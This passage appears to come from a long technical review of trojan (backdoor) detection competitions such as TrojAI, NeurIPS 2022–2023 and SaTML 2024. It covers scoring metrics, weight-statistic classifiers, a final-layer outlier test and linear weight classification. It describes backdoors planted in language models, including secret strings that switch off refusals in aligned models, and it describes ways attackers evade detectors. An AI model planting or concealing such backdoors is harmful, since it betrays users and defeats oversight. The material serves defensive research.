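# Winning Strategies in Trojan Detection Competitions

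## What the competitions asked for and how entries were scored

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model to appear only when the input contains a chosen pattern. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the trojan. In trojan detection competitions, the organisers train a large set of neural networks, plant trojans in some or all of them, and ask entrants to identify which networks carry a trojan or what pattern triggers it.

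The longest-running contest was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests and the public leaderboard. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, held competitions in 2022 and 2023, and SaTML, a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, held one in 2024.

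TrojAI dealt only with finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that many organisations take models from outside vendors or public repositories and cannot see the training data. Searching that data for poisoned examples was therefore outside the programme's scope.

### Trojans, triggers and targets

The pattern that activates a trojan is its trigger, and the output that the trojan forces is its target. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* illustrates both with a traffic-sign classifier. An attacker adds a few training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled "speed limit sign". The trained model still classifies plain stop signs correctly, but the yellow square (the trigger) makes it output "speed limit sign" (the target).

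Reese and colleagues give a text example in which the trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The test team fine-tuned a language model to give a fixed reply when this phrase was inserted into a prompt. In a later round, the trigger was still a literal word or phrase, but the target response was less strictly defined. The model answered the user's question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for a fictional product.

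Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the target output. If someone pastes the yellow square onto 200 new pictures of stop signs and the model classifies 194 of them as speed limit signs, the ASR is 97%.

A global trigger makes a model assign inputs of any class to the target class, while a class-conditional trigger works on only one source class. The TrojAI team enforced this restriction by putting the same patch on images of other classes and leaving their labels correct. Class-conditional triggers are harder to find because the right patch has no effect when an entrant tries it on the wrong class. Instead of small patches, some image rounds used colour filters over the whole picture, which defeat methods that look for a compact spot. Outside image classification, triggers cause other kinds of failure, such as an object detector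 failing to mark a zebra or an agent in a grid world walking into lava.

Weaknesses that nobody planted can look much the same from outside as planted ones. A badly trained model may consistently confuse two classes, and almost any image classifier has adversarial examples, inputs that someone has optimised after training to cause a mistake. A trigger-like weakness that a model picks up without an attacker is called a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues describe such false positives as a major problem throughout the programme. The test team tried to limit them by training models to be accurate and reasonably robust, but this only partly worked.

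### What entrants received and what they returned

Each TrojAI round had its own task and its own model population, meaning the clean and trojaned models that the organisers trained for it. Round 2 was typical. According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, entrants received 1,104 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, and were told which ones were. Each came with 10 to 20 clean example images per class. Entrants used these to build detectors, which NIST ran on 144 other models that the entrants never saw.

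Entrants packed their detector into a container, a single file holding a program together with all the software it needs. NIST's *Submission* sets out the procedure. The container ran on a machine without a network connection, once for each hidden model, and had to output one number between 0 and 1, the probability that the model was trojaned. The whole run had a time limit, and NIST entered 0.5 for any model the detector had not reached by then, so slow methods lost points. Reese and colleagues preferred this arrangement to sending out the test models because entrants could have inspected those by hand, and the programme was meant to produce automatic detectors.

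Entrants could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, so they could use trial and error to get closer to the hidden answers. NIST therefore kept an additional holdout set. In round 1, five containers from four teams met the success threshold on the test set, and three of those five, from two teams, met it again on the holdout set, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020).

The models and data available to detectors changed over the years. From round 9, the container could also access the round's training models while it ran, and it had to include a mode for retuning the detector on a new set of models. From round 10, it could also access the clean dataset into which the organisers had inserted triggers. The test team deliberately released fewer labelled models because it wanted detectors that needed few examples, and in some later rounds it released only one clean model and one trojaned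 model.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 NeurIPS challenge, whose main detection track used 3,000 networks split equally into training, validation and test sets. All were image classifiers trained on one of four standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Entrants had the unlabelled test networks on their own machines and uploaded only predictions. The official rules, *Tracks*, allowed five submissions in total on the test set and forbade entrants to train extra networks, which would have favoured teams with more computing power.

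The organisers designed these trojans to be hard to find. They fine-tuned the trojans into clean networks and penalised the resulting networks for differing from clean ones. They also trained each network to react to its exact trigger and not to similar patterns.

In two further tracks, entrants knew that the networks contained trojans. In one, they named the target label. In the other, they marked the position and shape of the trigger patch and were scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. In the evasive track, entrants planted trojans themselves, with an average ASR of at least 97%, and tried to get them past a set of baseline detectors. The organisers then used one of the three best evasion methods to train 1,000 new MNIST networks for a final round, in which entrants had no training data and were supposed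 to apply their existing detectors unmodified.

In 2023 the organisers moved to language models and dropped the yes-or-no question. Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge (2023) received one model containing 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. They knew all the target texts and 200 of the triggers. For each target, they had to submit 20 guesses at the remaining triggers, and each guess had to be between 5 and 50 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word). Recall measured how closely the guesses matched the planted triggers. REASR, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measured how well the guesses made the model produce the target text. A guess can score well on REASR but badly on recall, because a string quite unlike the planted trigger may still produce the target. The organisers ranked entries by a score that combined the two measures.

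In the 2024 SaTML competition, entrants searched for universal backdoors in five aligned language models, meaning models trained to refuse harmful requests. The organisers had planted a secret string in each model, and adding it to any request switched the refusals off. A reward model, which rates how acceptable an answer is, scored the replies produced with the entrants' candidate strings, and the lowest ratings won.

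| Competition | Year | Model types | What entrants received | What they returned | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | 2020–2024 | Image classifiers, object detectors, text models, malware classifiers, reinforcement-learning agents, large language models | Labelled training models, often with clean inputs | A program that gives each hidden model a probability | Cross-entropy, later AUROC |
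| NeurIPS 2022, detection | 2022 | Image classifiers | 1,000 labelled networks | A score for each of 1,000 test networks | AUROC |
| NeurIPS 2022, target label | 2022 | Image classifiers, all trojaned | 500 networks with their targets | A target label for each test network | Accuracy |
| NeurIPS 2022, trigger synthesis | 2022 | Image classifiers, all trojaned | 500 networks with their trigger positions | Position and shape of each trigger | IoU |
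| NeurIPS 2022, evasive trojans | 2022 | MNIST classifiers | 200 clean networks and 200 attack specifications | 200 trojaned networks | Highest AUROC among baseline detectors (lower is better) |
| NeurIPS 2022, final round | 2022 | MNIST classifiers | 1,000 unlabelled networks | A score for each network | AUROC |
| NeurIPS 2023, trojan track | 2023 | Large language models, in two sizes | One model, 100 targets, triggers of 200 trojans | 20 guessed triggers per target | Recall and REASR combined |
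| SaTML 2024 | 2024 | Aligned large language models | Five trojaned models | One trigger string per model | Reward-model rating (lower is better) |

### Key to the TrojAI rounds

Some publications cite TrojAI rounds by number, and others by a name that combines the task and date. The key below follows the order in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*, with model counts from Reese and colleagues.

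| Round | Name | Training models | Hidden test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | image-classification-jun2020 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | image-classification-aug2020 | 1,104 | 144 |
| 3 | image-classification-dec2020 | 1,008 | 288 |
| 4 | image-classification-feb2021 | 1,007 | 288 |
| 5 | nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021 | 1,656 | 504 |
| 6 | nlp-sentiment-classification-apr2021 | 48 | 480 |
| 7 | nlp-named-entity-recognition-may2021 | 192 | 384 |
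| 8 | nlp-question-answering-sep2021 | 120 | 360 |
| 9 | nlp-summary-jan2022 | 210 | 420 |
| 10 | object-detection-jul2022 (aug2022 in the final report) | 144 | 144 |
| 11 | image-classification-sep2022 | 288 | 216 |
| 12 | cyber-pdf-dec2022 | 120 | 120 |
| 13 | object-detection-feb2023 | 121 | 185 |
| 14 | rl-lavaworld-jul2023 | 238 | 238 |
| 15 | nlp-question-answering-aug2023 | 120 | 240 |
| 16 | rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 | 222 | 296 |
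| 17 | cyber-apk-nov2023 | 120 | 120 |
| 18 | cyber-network-c2-feb2024 | 48 | 48 |

In the round names, "nlp" stands for natural language processing, "rl" for reinforcement learning and "cyber" for security tasks, mostly malware detection. Later rounds usually go by name alone. The later detection rounds are cyber-network-c2-mar2024, llm-pretrain-apr2024, cyber-pe-aug2024, rl-colorful-memory-sep2024, rl-safetygymnasium-oct2024, llm-instruct-oct2024 and cyber-git-dec2024. In two others, which have "mitigation" in their names, entrants had to remove trojans rather than detect them.

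### Cross-entropy and AUROC

TrojAI began with cross-entropy (CE) as its main score. If a detector assigns probability p to "trojaned", its penalty is −ln p for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. The CE is the average penalty over all models, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.693 regardless of which models are trojaned. The threshold for beating round 1 was half that, 0.3465.

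AUROC, or AUC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. This is the fraction of all pairs of one trojaned and one clean model that are ranked in the right order, with each tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

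Take four models, two trojaned and two clean, and three invented detectors.

| | Truth | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Trojaned | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Model 2 | Trojaned | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Model 3 | Clean | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Model 4 | Clean | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cross-entropy | | 0.34 | 1.33 | 0.51 |

Detector A scores both trojaned models above both clean ones, so all four pairs are in order. Its cross-entropy (CE) losses are 0.105, 0.511, 0.511 and 0.223, which average 0.34. Detector B ranks the models just as well but gives all of them high probabilities. Its losses on the clean models, 3 and 4, are 3.00 and 2.30, and its average loss is nearly twice that of answering 0.5 every time. Detector C gets one pair wrong (model 2 falls below model 3) but still has a far better CE than B. C would therefore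 rank above B on a leaderboard sorted by CE but below B on one sorted by AUROC.

One TrojAI entry of August 2020 had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but a CE of 6.19, about nine times the loss from answering 0.5 for every model. For the average to be that high, the detector must have given the true answer a probability of about 0.002 or less on at least some models. In a milder case from the final report, a detector based on model weights reached an AUC of 0.72 in round 18 with a CE of 0.97.

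Entrants learned to limit the loss from confident mistakes by clipping their probabilities, which means keeping them from getting too close to 0 or 1. Calling a clean model trojaned with probability 0.999999 gives a loss of 13.8, which adds almost 0.1 to the average over 144 models. Clipping that probability to 0.95 reduces the loss to 3.0, although it doesn't make the detector any better at telling clean models from trojaned ones.

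NIST's rules still used CE as the score at the time of round 10, in 2022, but the programme eventually made AUROC its main metric. Reese and colleagues give calibration as the reason. Early detectors were often right when their outputs were cut off at 0.5, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, and teams spent a good deal of time adjusting them to improve the score. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a user with a single suspicious model can't use a good AUROC to choose a cut-off.

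Neither number is easy to compare across rounds. NIST's *Results* warns that leaderboard losses describe performance on a particular dataset, not the general quality of a detector. Small test sets also make the AUROC sensitive to single errors. The round llm-pretrain-apr2024 had only 12 test models. If half of them were trojaned, there would be just 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and ranking a single pair in the wrong order would change the AUROC by almost 0.03.

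### The main kinds of method

Many entries relied on a meta-classifier, a classifier that takes another model as input and outputs the probability that it is trojaned. Some teams used weight features, which are numbers computed from the model's parameters without running the model. Others ran the model on chosen inputs and used query features, which come from its outputs, activations or gradients.

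Trigger inversion optimises an input pattern until it behaves like a trigger, then uses an anomaly score to measure how far the result differs from what the same search finds in clean models. With language models, one can sometimes reconstruct the planted output text without first finding the trigger, which is called target inversion. Several teams combined different kinds of detectors in one entry.

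## Classifiers trained on summary statistics of the weights

Planting a trojan changes a network's weights, so a detector can look for the change without running the network. This is hard to learn because an image classifier can have millions of weights, and TrojAI entrants often had only 100 or 200 labelled networks to learn from. Several successful teams therefore reduced each layer to a short list of statistics and trained an ordinary classifier on the lists.

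### From weights to a feature vector

Reese and colleagues describe a pipeline of this kind that the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley built for TrojAI. The program reads the model file layer by layer and flattens each convolutional layer's four-dimensional weight array into a matrix. It then computes statistics over either the whole layer or each channel separately. Whole-layer statistics give a shorter list, but per-channel statistics often capture differences that help distinguish trojaned models from clean ones.

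The table lists the main statistics. The weights of one layer are w₁ to w_N, with mean m and standard deviation s. Arranged as a matrix, the same weights have entries aᵢⱼ. The matrix's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the factors by which it stretches its input along perpendicular directions.

| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | smallest and largest wᵢ | Extreme weights |
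| Mean | m = (1/N) Σ wᵢ | Overall shift |
| Standard deviation | s = √[(1/N) Σ (wᵢ − m)²] | Spread |
| Skewness | (1/N) Σ [(wᵢ − m)/s]³ | Lopsidedness |
| Kurtosis | (1/N) Σ [(wᵢ − m)/s]⁴ | Weight in the tails |
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute values of aᵢⱼ | Total size |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σ aᵢⱼ²) = √(Σ σₖ²) | Size, with large weights counting more |
| Nuclear norm | Σ σₖ | Total stretching |
| Stable rank | Σ σₖ² / σ₁² | Roughly how many directions matter |
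| Condition number | largest σ / smallest σ | Imbalance between directions |
| Histogram entropy | −Σ p ln p over the bins | How evenly the weights fill their range |

Stable rank needs an example. A matrix with singular values 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 12/4 = 3, because all three directions count equally. If the first value rises to 6, the stable rank drops to 44/36, or about 1.2. A trojan that made a layer respond much more strongly to one particular pattern could have this effect. (The final report writes the denominator as the squared L2 norm and defines that norm as the root of the sum of squares. Taken literally, this would give every matrix a stable rank of 1, so the norm meant must be the largest singular value.)

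The program joins the statistics from all layers into one vector, always in the same order. Twenty layers with 15 statistics each would give 300 numbers per model. The team then trains a classifier on the vectors of the labelled models. ICSI used random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For a new model, the program computes the vector in the same way, and the classifier outputs a probability that the model is trojaned.

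A team from Indiana University Bloomington (IUB) used similar statistics in TrojAI. For each weight array, it computed the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, along with histograms of the weights and of their absolute values. For convolutional layers, it also used the few largest singular values and their maximum, minimum and mean.

### Why neuron order does not matter

The hidden neurons of a network have no natural order. If neurons 5 and 9 of a layer trade places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network still computes exactly the same function. In matrix terms, let W₁ hold the weights into a hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, and let P be a permutation matrix, which only reorders rows. Then

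W₂Pᵀ f(PW₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

for every input x, where f is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. Two networks that started from different random weights may therefore have learned much the same thing in different positions. A classifier that compares the weight in row 5, column 1 across such networks is comparing unrelated numbers.

Shuffling a layer's weights doesn't change their mean, spread, skewness, norms or histogram. Reordering whole rows or columns of the weight matrix also preserves its singular values. If the matrix A has singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ contains the singular values, then PAQ = (PU)Σ(VᵀQ) for any permutation matrices P and Q. PU and VᵀQ are also orthogonal, so PAQ has the same singular values as A.

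Singular values depend on how the program flattens a convolutional array into a matrix, so it has to flatten every model's arrays in the same way. Statistics computed channel by channel also bring back the ordering problem, at least in the hidden layers, because channel 12 of a hidden layer in one network need not correspond to channel 12 in another. The red, green and blue channels of an input image don't have this problem because they always arrive in the same order.

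Summary statistics also discard much of the information in the weights. Randomly shuffling all the weights in a layer would break the network but leave the layer's mean, skewness and histogram unchanged. It would generally change the singular values, which is one reason to include them.

### The NeurIPS challenge of 2022

This approach had its best-known win in the main detection track at NeurIPS 2022. Mazeika and colleagues report AUROC, as a percentage, for the top three entries in each round and for three existing detectors used as baselines.

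| Detection track | AUROC | Final round | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exness | 99.98 | Di Tang | 100.00 |
| QCRI | 99.96 | IUB | 100.00 |
| HRI | 99.5 | Exness | 99.7 |
| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 73.7 | Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 60.3 |
| MNTD (baseline) | 63.4 | MNTD (baseline) | 49.8 |
| ABS (baseline) | 62.9 | ABS (baseline) | 49.0 |

The 500 trojaned and 500 clean test networks form 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. Exness's score of 99.98 means it put about 50 of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with nearly 66,000 for Neural Cleanse.

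None of the baselines classifies a network by its weights. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each label and checks whether one is abnormally small. MNTD trains a set of input queries together with a small classifier that takes the network's responses as input. ABS stimulates individual neurons and measures how the output changes. In the competition forum post *Primary Round Concluded*, co-organiser Mantas Mazeika (mmazeika, 2022) gave a caveat about the gap between the entries and two of these baselines. The organisers had rewritten Neural Cleanse in another programming framework and adapted ABS to the competition's networks, but had not yet checked either version with the original developers.

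Three employees of Exness, an online trading company, entered as a team. They computed simple summary statistics from each layer's parameters, joined them and trained simple regressors (models that output a number rather than a yes or no) on the result. According to Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), the team went through three solutions to the main task over four months, switching each time because competitors were catching up, and ran every experiment on one home-built computer.

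The 99.98 can't all be credited to summary statistics. Mazeika and colleagues say that the approach did well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, which were all convolutional. They don't say this of the GTSRB networks, which were vision transformers and made up a quarter of the test set. An entry that guessed on that quarter could not have come near 99.98, so the team must have had a method that worked there too. Exness used trigger inversion for part of its work, and most winning teams varied their method by architecture.

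In July 2022, an entrant found a loophole in the validation networks. *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (mmazeika, 2022) then announced replacement networks and banned features that were "clearly loopholes", such as a counter in some layers that records how many batches of data a network has trained on. It expressly allowed any feature derived from the trained parameters, so entrants could use weight statistics.

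The classifiers could have detected extra training rather than trojans. The organisers made each trojaned network by fine-tuning a clean one, so a classifier could score well by recognising the fine-tuning if the clean networks had no comparable extra training. Mazeika and colleagues report no experiment that would separate the two explanations.

The other rule in Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) let entrants use statistics of the whole set of unlabelled validation or test networks, for instance by clustering the networks or by treating their own confident predictions as extra labels. Someone judging a single downloaded model can't do this because they have no such set.

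### The final round and the time-series classifier

The final round was a harder test of whether the detectors generalised. The organisers planted the trojans with a method from NJUST, a team that had done well in the evasive track. The mmazeika (2022) post *Final Round Dataset* explains that these MNIST networks followed the same distribution of attack specifications as before, and that the organisers withheld training data to measure how the new planting method affected existing detectors. Exness still reached 99.7, while MNTD and ABS fell to chance.

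This is evidence that trained detectors transfer, but it covers only a small change in conditions, because the dataset, the network architecture and the kinds of trigger all stayed the same. The evasive track had also scored entrants against three detectors that all rely on a network's outputs, so NJUST had no particular reason to hide traces in the weights.

Mazeika and colleagues describe the IUB entry as a deep time-series classifier that worked directly on the network's parameters. A time-series classifier normally detects characteristic shapes in a sequence of measurements, such as a heart trace. Here the sequence was a list of numbers from the model file. The classifier slides small filters along the list, and each filter responds to a certain local pattern in the numbers. A later layer combines the responses to decide whether the network contains a trojan.

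Reese and colleagues report that the classifiers the Indiana team applied to extracted features in TrojAI included InceptionTime and ROCKET. InceptionTime runs filters of several lengths in parallel, so it can find both short and long patterns. ROCKET is much faster because it uses many random filters that it never adjusts and trains only a linear classifier on their responses. A plain multilayer perceptron was a third option, but it was more likely to miss intricate patterns.

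When the input is the raw parameter sequence, this method lacks the protection against reordered neurons that summary statistics offer. That evidently didn't matter on small MNIST networks, where IUB ranked every pair correctly to the precision of the published score. The other perfect score may not be independent confirmation, because the final report lists Di Tang among the Indiana researchers, and Mazeika and colleagues describe a final-round method only for the entry under IUB's name.

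These results surprised the organisers because a network has far more parameters than an image has pixels, so a classifier trained on parameters should struggle. They took the scores as a sign that it may be difficult to insert a trojan without greatly changing the weights.

### ICSI's results in TrojAI

TrojAI tested the approach on a much wider range of models. Reese and colleagues give ICSI's results for seven consecutive rounds, shown here with the number of labelled training models in each. The team retuned the method for each round because the tasks and architectures differed, so the results do not come from a single trained detector.

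| Round | Task | Training models | AUC | CE | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 120 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
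| 17 | Malware detection | 120 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Malware detection | 48 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

In five of the seven rounds the AUC was 0.95 or higher, on tasks as different as answering questions and steering an agent through a grid. The pipeline also needed little compute, except in round 13, where the team extracted a very large number of features and computed eigenvalues for many weight arrays.

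Round 13 was nevertheless one of the two failures. Its CE of 0.64 is only slightly better than the 0.693 that constant answers of 0.5 would score. The final report lists an AUC of 0.93 for another method on the same round, so the trojans were detectable. ICSI reached an AUC of 0.99 in round 12 with almost the same number of training models, so a shortage of them does not fully explain the failure.

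In round 18 the cross-entropy (CE) was 0.97, worse than predicting a probability of 0.5 every time. Reese and colleagues attribute the wide variation in CE, despite mostly high AUC, to occasional confident errors.

Round 18 also had by far the fewest training models of the seven, which makes overfitting and badly calibrated probabilities more likely. The AUC is uncertain too, because there were only 48 test models. If half of them were trojaned, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.87.

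### The effect of model size

ICSI also varied model size while keeping the dataset and trigger type fixed. Detection accuracy fell as the models grew.

The team attributes this to a large model having more places to hide a change. Suppose a trigger has to add 10 to the score of the target class, and it works through a set of weights that each multiply an activation of 1. With ten such weights, each has to grow by 1, which is 20 standard deviations if the ordinary standard deviation of the weights is 0.05. With 10,000 weights, each has to grow by only 0.001, a fiftieth of a standard deviation, so no single weight stands out.

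Reese and colleagues extend the argument to the difficulty of the task, and argue that how visible a trojan is depends on the network's spare capacity rather than its size as such. A network that needs nearly all its capacity for its main task has little room for a trojan, so the trojan's changes are more likely to show. A very large network on a simple task has many weights that hardly matter, and changes to them blend into the existing noise.

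The final report gives two reasons for caution about the trend. First, larger models have more layers and channels and so yield more features, and a classifier with more features needs more labelled models to avoid overfitting. If the number of labelled models stays the same, accuracy may drop even when the trojans are no better hidden. Second, the models of different sizes belonged to different families, which aren't strictly comparable. ResNet and VGG are two common designs for image classifiers, and trojans may show up more clearly in the weights of ResNet-like networks than in VGG-like ones.

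A cleaner experiment would use one family of networks at several widths and keep the number of features constant. Until then, the trend shows that this pipeline does worse on larger models when labelled examples are scarce. That matters in practice whatever the cause, but it doesn't show that the traces disappear.

### An outlier test on the final layer

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) avoided most of the need for training data by examining only the final layer. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, they argue that a trojan tends to enlarge its target class's weights in that layer because of how networks train.

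The final layer has one row of weights per class. To score class i, the network multiplies row Wᵢ by z, the list of features from the layer below. In most architectures z comes from a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so no feature is ever negative. For one training example, the update to the row is

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z

where η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 if the example's label is i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the probability that the network currently gives to class i. The bracket is positive only for examples with label i. A normal row therefore gains positive multiples of the features of its own class and loses multiples of the features of all the others.

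Poisoned examples come from every class but all have the target label, so the target row gains positive multiples of features from every class. Because the features are never negative, each gain increases the row's sum. This argument assumes a global trigger. With a class-conditional trigger, the extra increase comes only from the classes the trigger applies to.

To decide whether one row is abnormally large, the team used Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the largest and second-largest values by the whole range:

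Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Take an invented model with eight classes and only four features.

| Class | Weights in its row | Row sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1, 0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2, −0.3, −0.2, 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, −0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | −0.2, −0.1, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 0.1, −0.3, −0.2, 0.6 | 0.2 |
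| 8 | −0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 |

The largest sum is 1.0, the next is 0.2 and the smallest is −0.3, so Q = 0.8/1.3 = 0.62. For eight values, the published tables put the critical value at 0.468 for 90% confidence. The test therefore flags the model and names class 4 as the likely target. Had the sum for class 4 been 0.3, Q would have been 0.1/0.6 = 0.17, and the model would have passed as clean. (Fields and colleagues average each row instead of summing it, which gives the same Q because every row has the same number of weights.)

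The test needs no labelled models if one uses the published critical value. Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation in final-layer weights differs between architectures and datasets, so labelled models help to set a better threshold. Even then, the threshold is the only number to tune, whereas a random forest has to learn from hundreds of features.

Fields and colleagues tested it on 174 trojaned and 502 clean TrojAI image classifiers. For triggers that were small coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of trojaned models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. The paper gives conflicting results for colour-filter triggers. At a false positive rate of 9%, the miss rate is 2% in the text but 16.3% in the table of error rates. The table also lists a miss rate of 19.7% at a false positive rate of 4%. Whether the text or the table is right, filters were harder to detect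 than polygons.

On a set of 60 traffic-sign classifiers, the test separated trojaned from clean models perfectly. It worked despite unequal numbers of training images per class, and the target row stood out whether the target class had 210 images or 2,250. Heavier poisoning tended to raise Q, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygon triggers and 0.51 for filter triggers, so an attacker who poisons more data to make the trigger more reliable may also make the trojan easier to detect.

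The method can fail when the target class's row of weights starts out unusually low. This happened with a trojaned model that estimated people's ages, where the weights in that row increased, but only slightly. In the invented example, suppose the trojan raised the sum for class 4 from 0.3 to 1.0. If the row had started at −0.8, the same increase of 0.7 would have brought it to −0.1, in the middle of the other classes, and Q would have been only 0.2.

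An attacker who knows about the test can also evade it. Fields and colleagues trained trojaned traffic-sign models with an added penalty on the gap between the average weight of the target row and that of the whole layer, which removed the outlier. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. These losses seem small for the attacker, especially if the buyer doesn't know what accuracy to expect. The penalty also visibly shifted a large block of target-row weights to the same small negative value, but Dixon's test doesn't check for that.

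Later work suggests that the target row can fail to stand out even when nobody is trying to hide it. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examined several architectures and attacks on CIFAR-10. They write the features of a triggered image as f(x) + δ, where δ is the change that the trigger causes. The target class t beats another class j when

(w_t − w_j)·f(x) + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j)

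is large enough, where w stands for a row of weights and b for the bias, a constant that the network adds to each class's score. Training can achieve this by enlarging the target row, but also by turning the row towards δ or by raising the bias. In a ResNet-18 with a trigger blended over the whole image, the average of the target row was unremarkable and the target class had the largest bias instead. In other models the trace lay in the upper quartile of the weights or in a longer lower tail.

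Yu and colleagues' own detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several indicators from the final layer's weights and biases and compares them with those of clean models. They report that it caught 97.17% of more than 5,000 trojaned models, covering 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger, with a false positive rate of 0.95% and a running time of about a millisecond per model. They built that benchmark themselves, so these figures do not come from the sequestered models used to test TrojAI entries.

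## Classifiers trained on the raw weights

Layer statistics don't preserve the position of each weight. Keeping the positions should help a detector if trojans tend to change the same weights in every model, but only if the weight at a given position plays the same role in each model.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, turned to individual weights after an odd result with norms. In the ResNet models of TrojAI's round 11, the Frobenius norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that a cut-off on them did no better than guessing, although a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. However, a random forest given the norm of every weight array classified 64% of held-out models correctly. The norms evidently carried some information, but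 the team had no good explanation of why.

### Two neurons in a different order

Take two small networks, each with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron, h₁ | max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) | max(0, x₁ + 3x₂) |
| Second hidden neuron, h₂ | max(0, x₁ + 3x₂) | max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) |
| Output | 4h₁ − h₂ | −h₁ + 4h₂ |
| First-layer weights as a list | 2, −1, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2, −1 |
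| Second-layer weights as a list | 4, −1 | −1, 4 |

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, A's hidden neurons give 5 and 6, and its output is 20 − 6 = 14. B's hidden neurons give 6 and 5, and its output is −6 + 20 = 14. The two networks also give the same output as each other for every other input, but the fourth weight in the list is 3 in A and −1 in B.

Suppose that a trojan always raises one weight from 3 to 6. The change appears in position 4 if the network has A's order and in position 2 if it has B's. If both orders are equally common, the fourth weight is 6 or −1 in trojaned networks and 3 or −1 in clean ones, which gives an AUC of only 0.625 for that weight. In a layer of 512 neurons, the affected neuron would be in any given position in about one of every 512 networks, and the AUC would be close to 0.5.

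In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) counted about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings of the neurons in a network with three layers of 512 neurons. They note that only the random seed determines which ordering training reaches.

Networks that start from the same weights largely avoid the problem. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network usually moves each weight only a little, so each neuron tends to keep its old role in every copy. The organisers made the models for many TrojAI rounds this way.

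### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues asked whether a single weighted sum of a model's parameters could separate trojaned models from clean ones. They trained one classifier per architecture and left out any parameter array whose size varied between models, such as the final layer of image classifiers with different numbers of classes. The full procedure has six steps.

1. Flatten the model's parameters into one long list, always in the same order.
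2. Subtract the reference model, which is the pre-trained network that all the models started from: T ← T − T_ref for each array T.
3. Divide each array by the standard deviation of its entries.
4. Train a separate logistic regression on each array, test it on labelled models held back for the purpose, and keep the 25 arrays with the best average AUC.
5. For each weight k in those arrays, measure how well it separates the labelled models by itself, and keep the 1,000 weights with the largest σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|.
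6. Fit a logistic regression to these weights: p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·t + b)), where t is the list of 1,000 values, w and b are learned, and p is the probability of a trojan.

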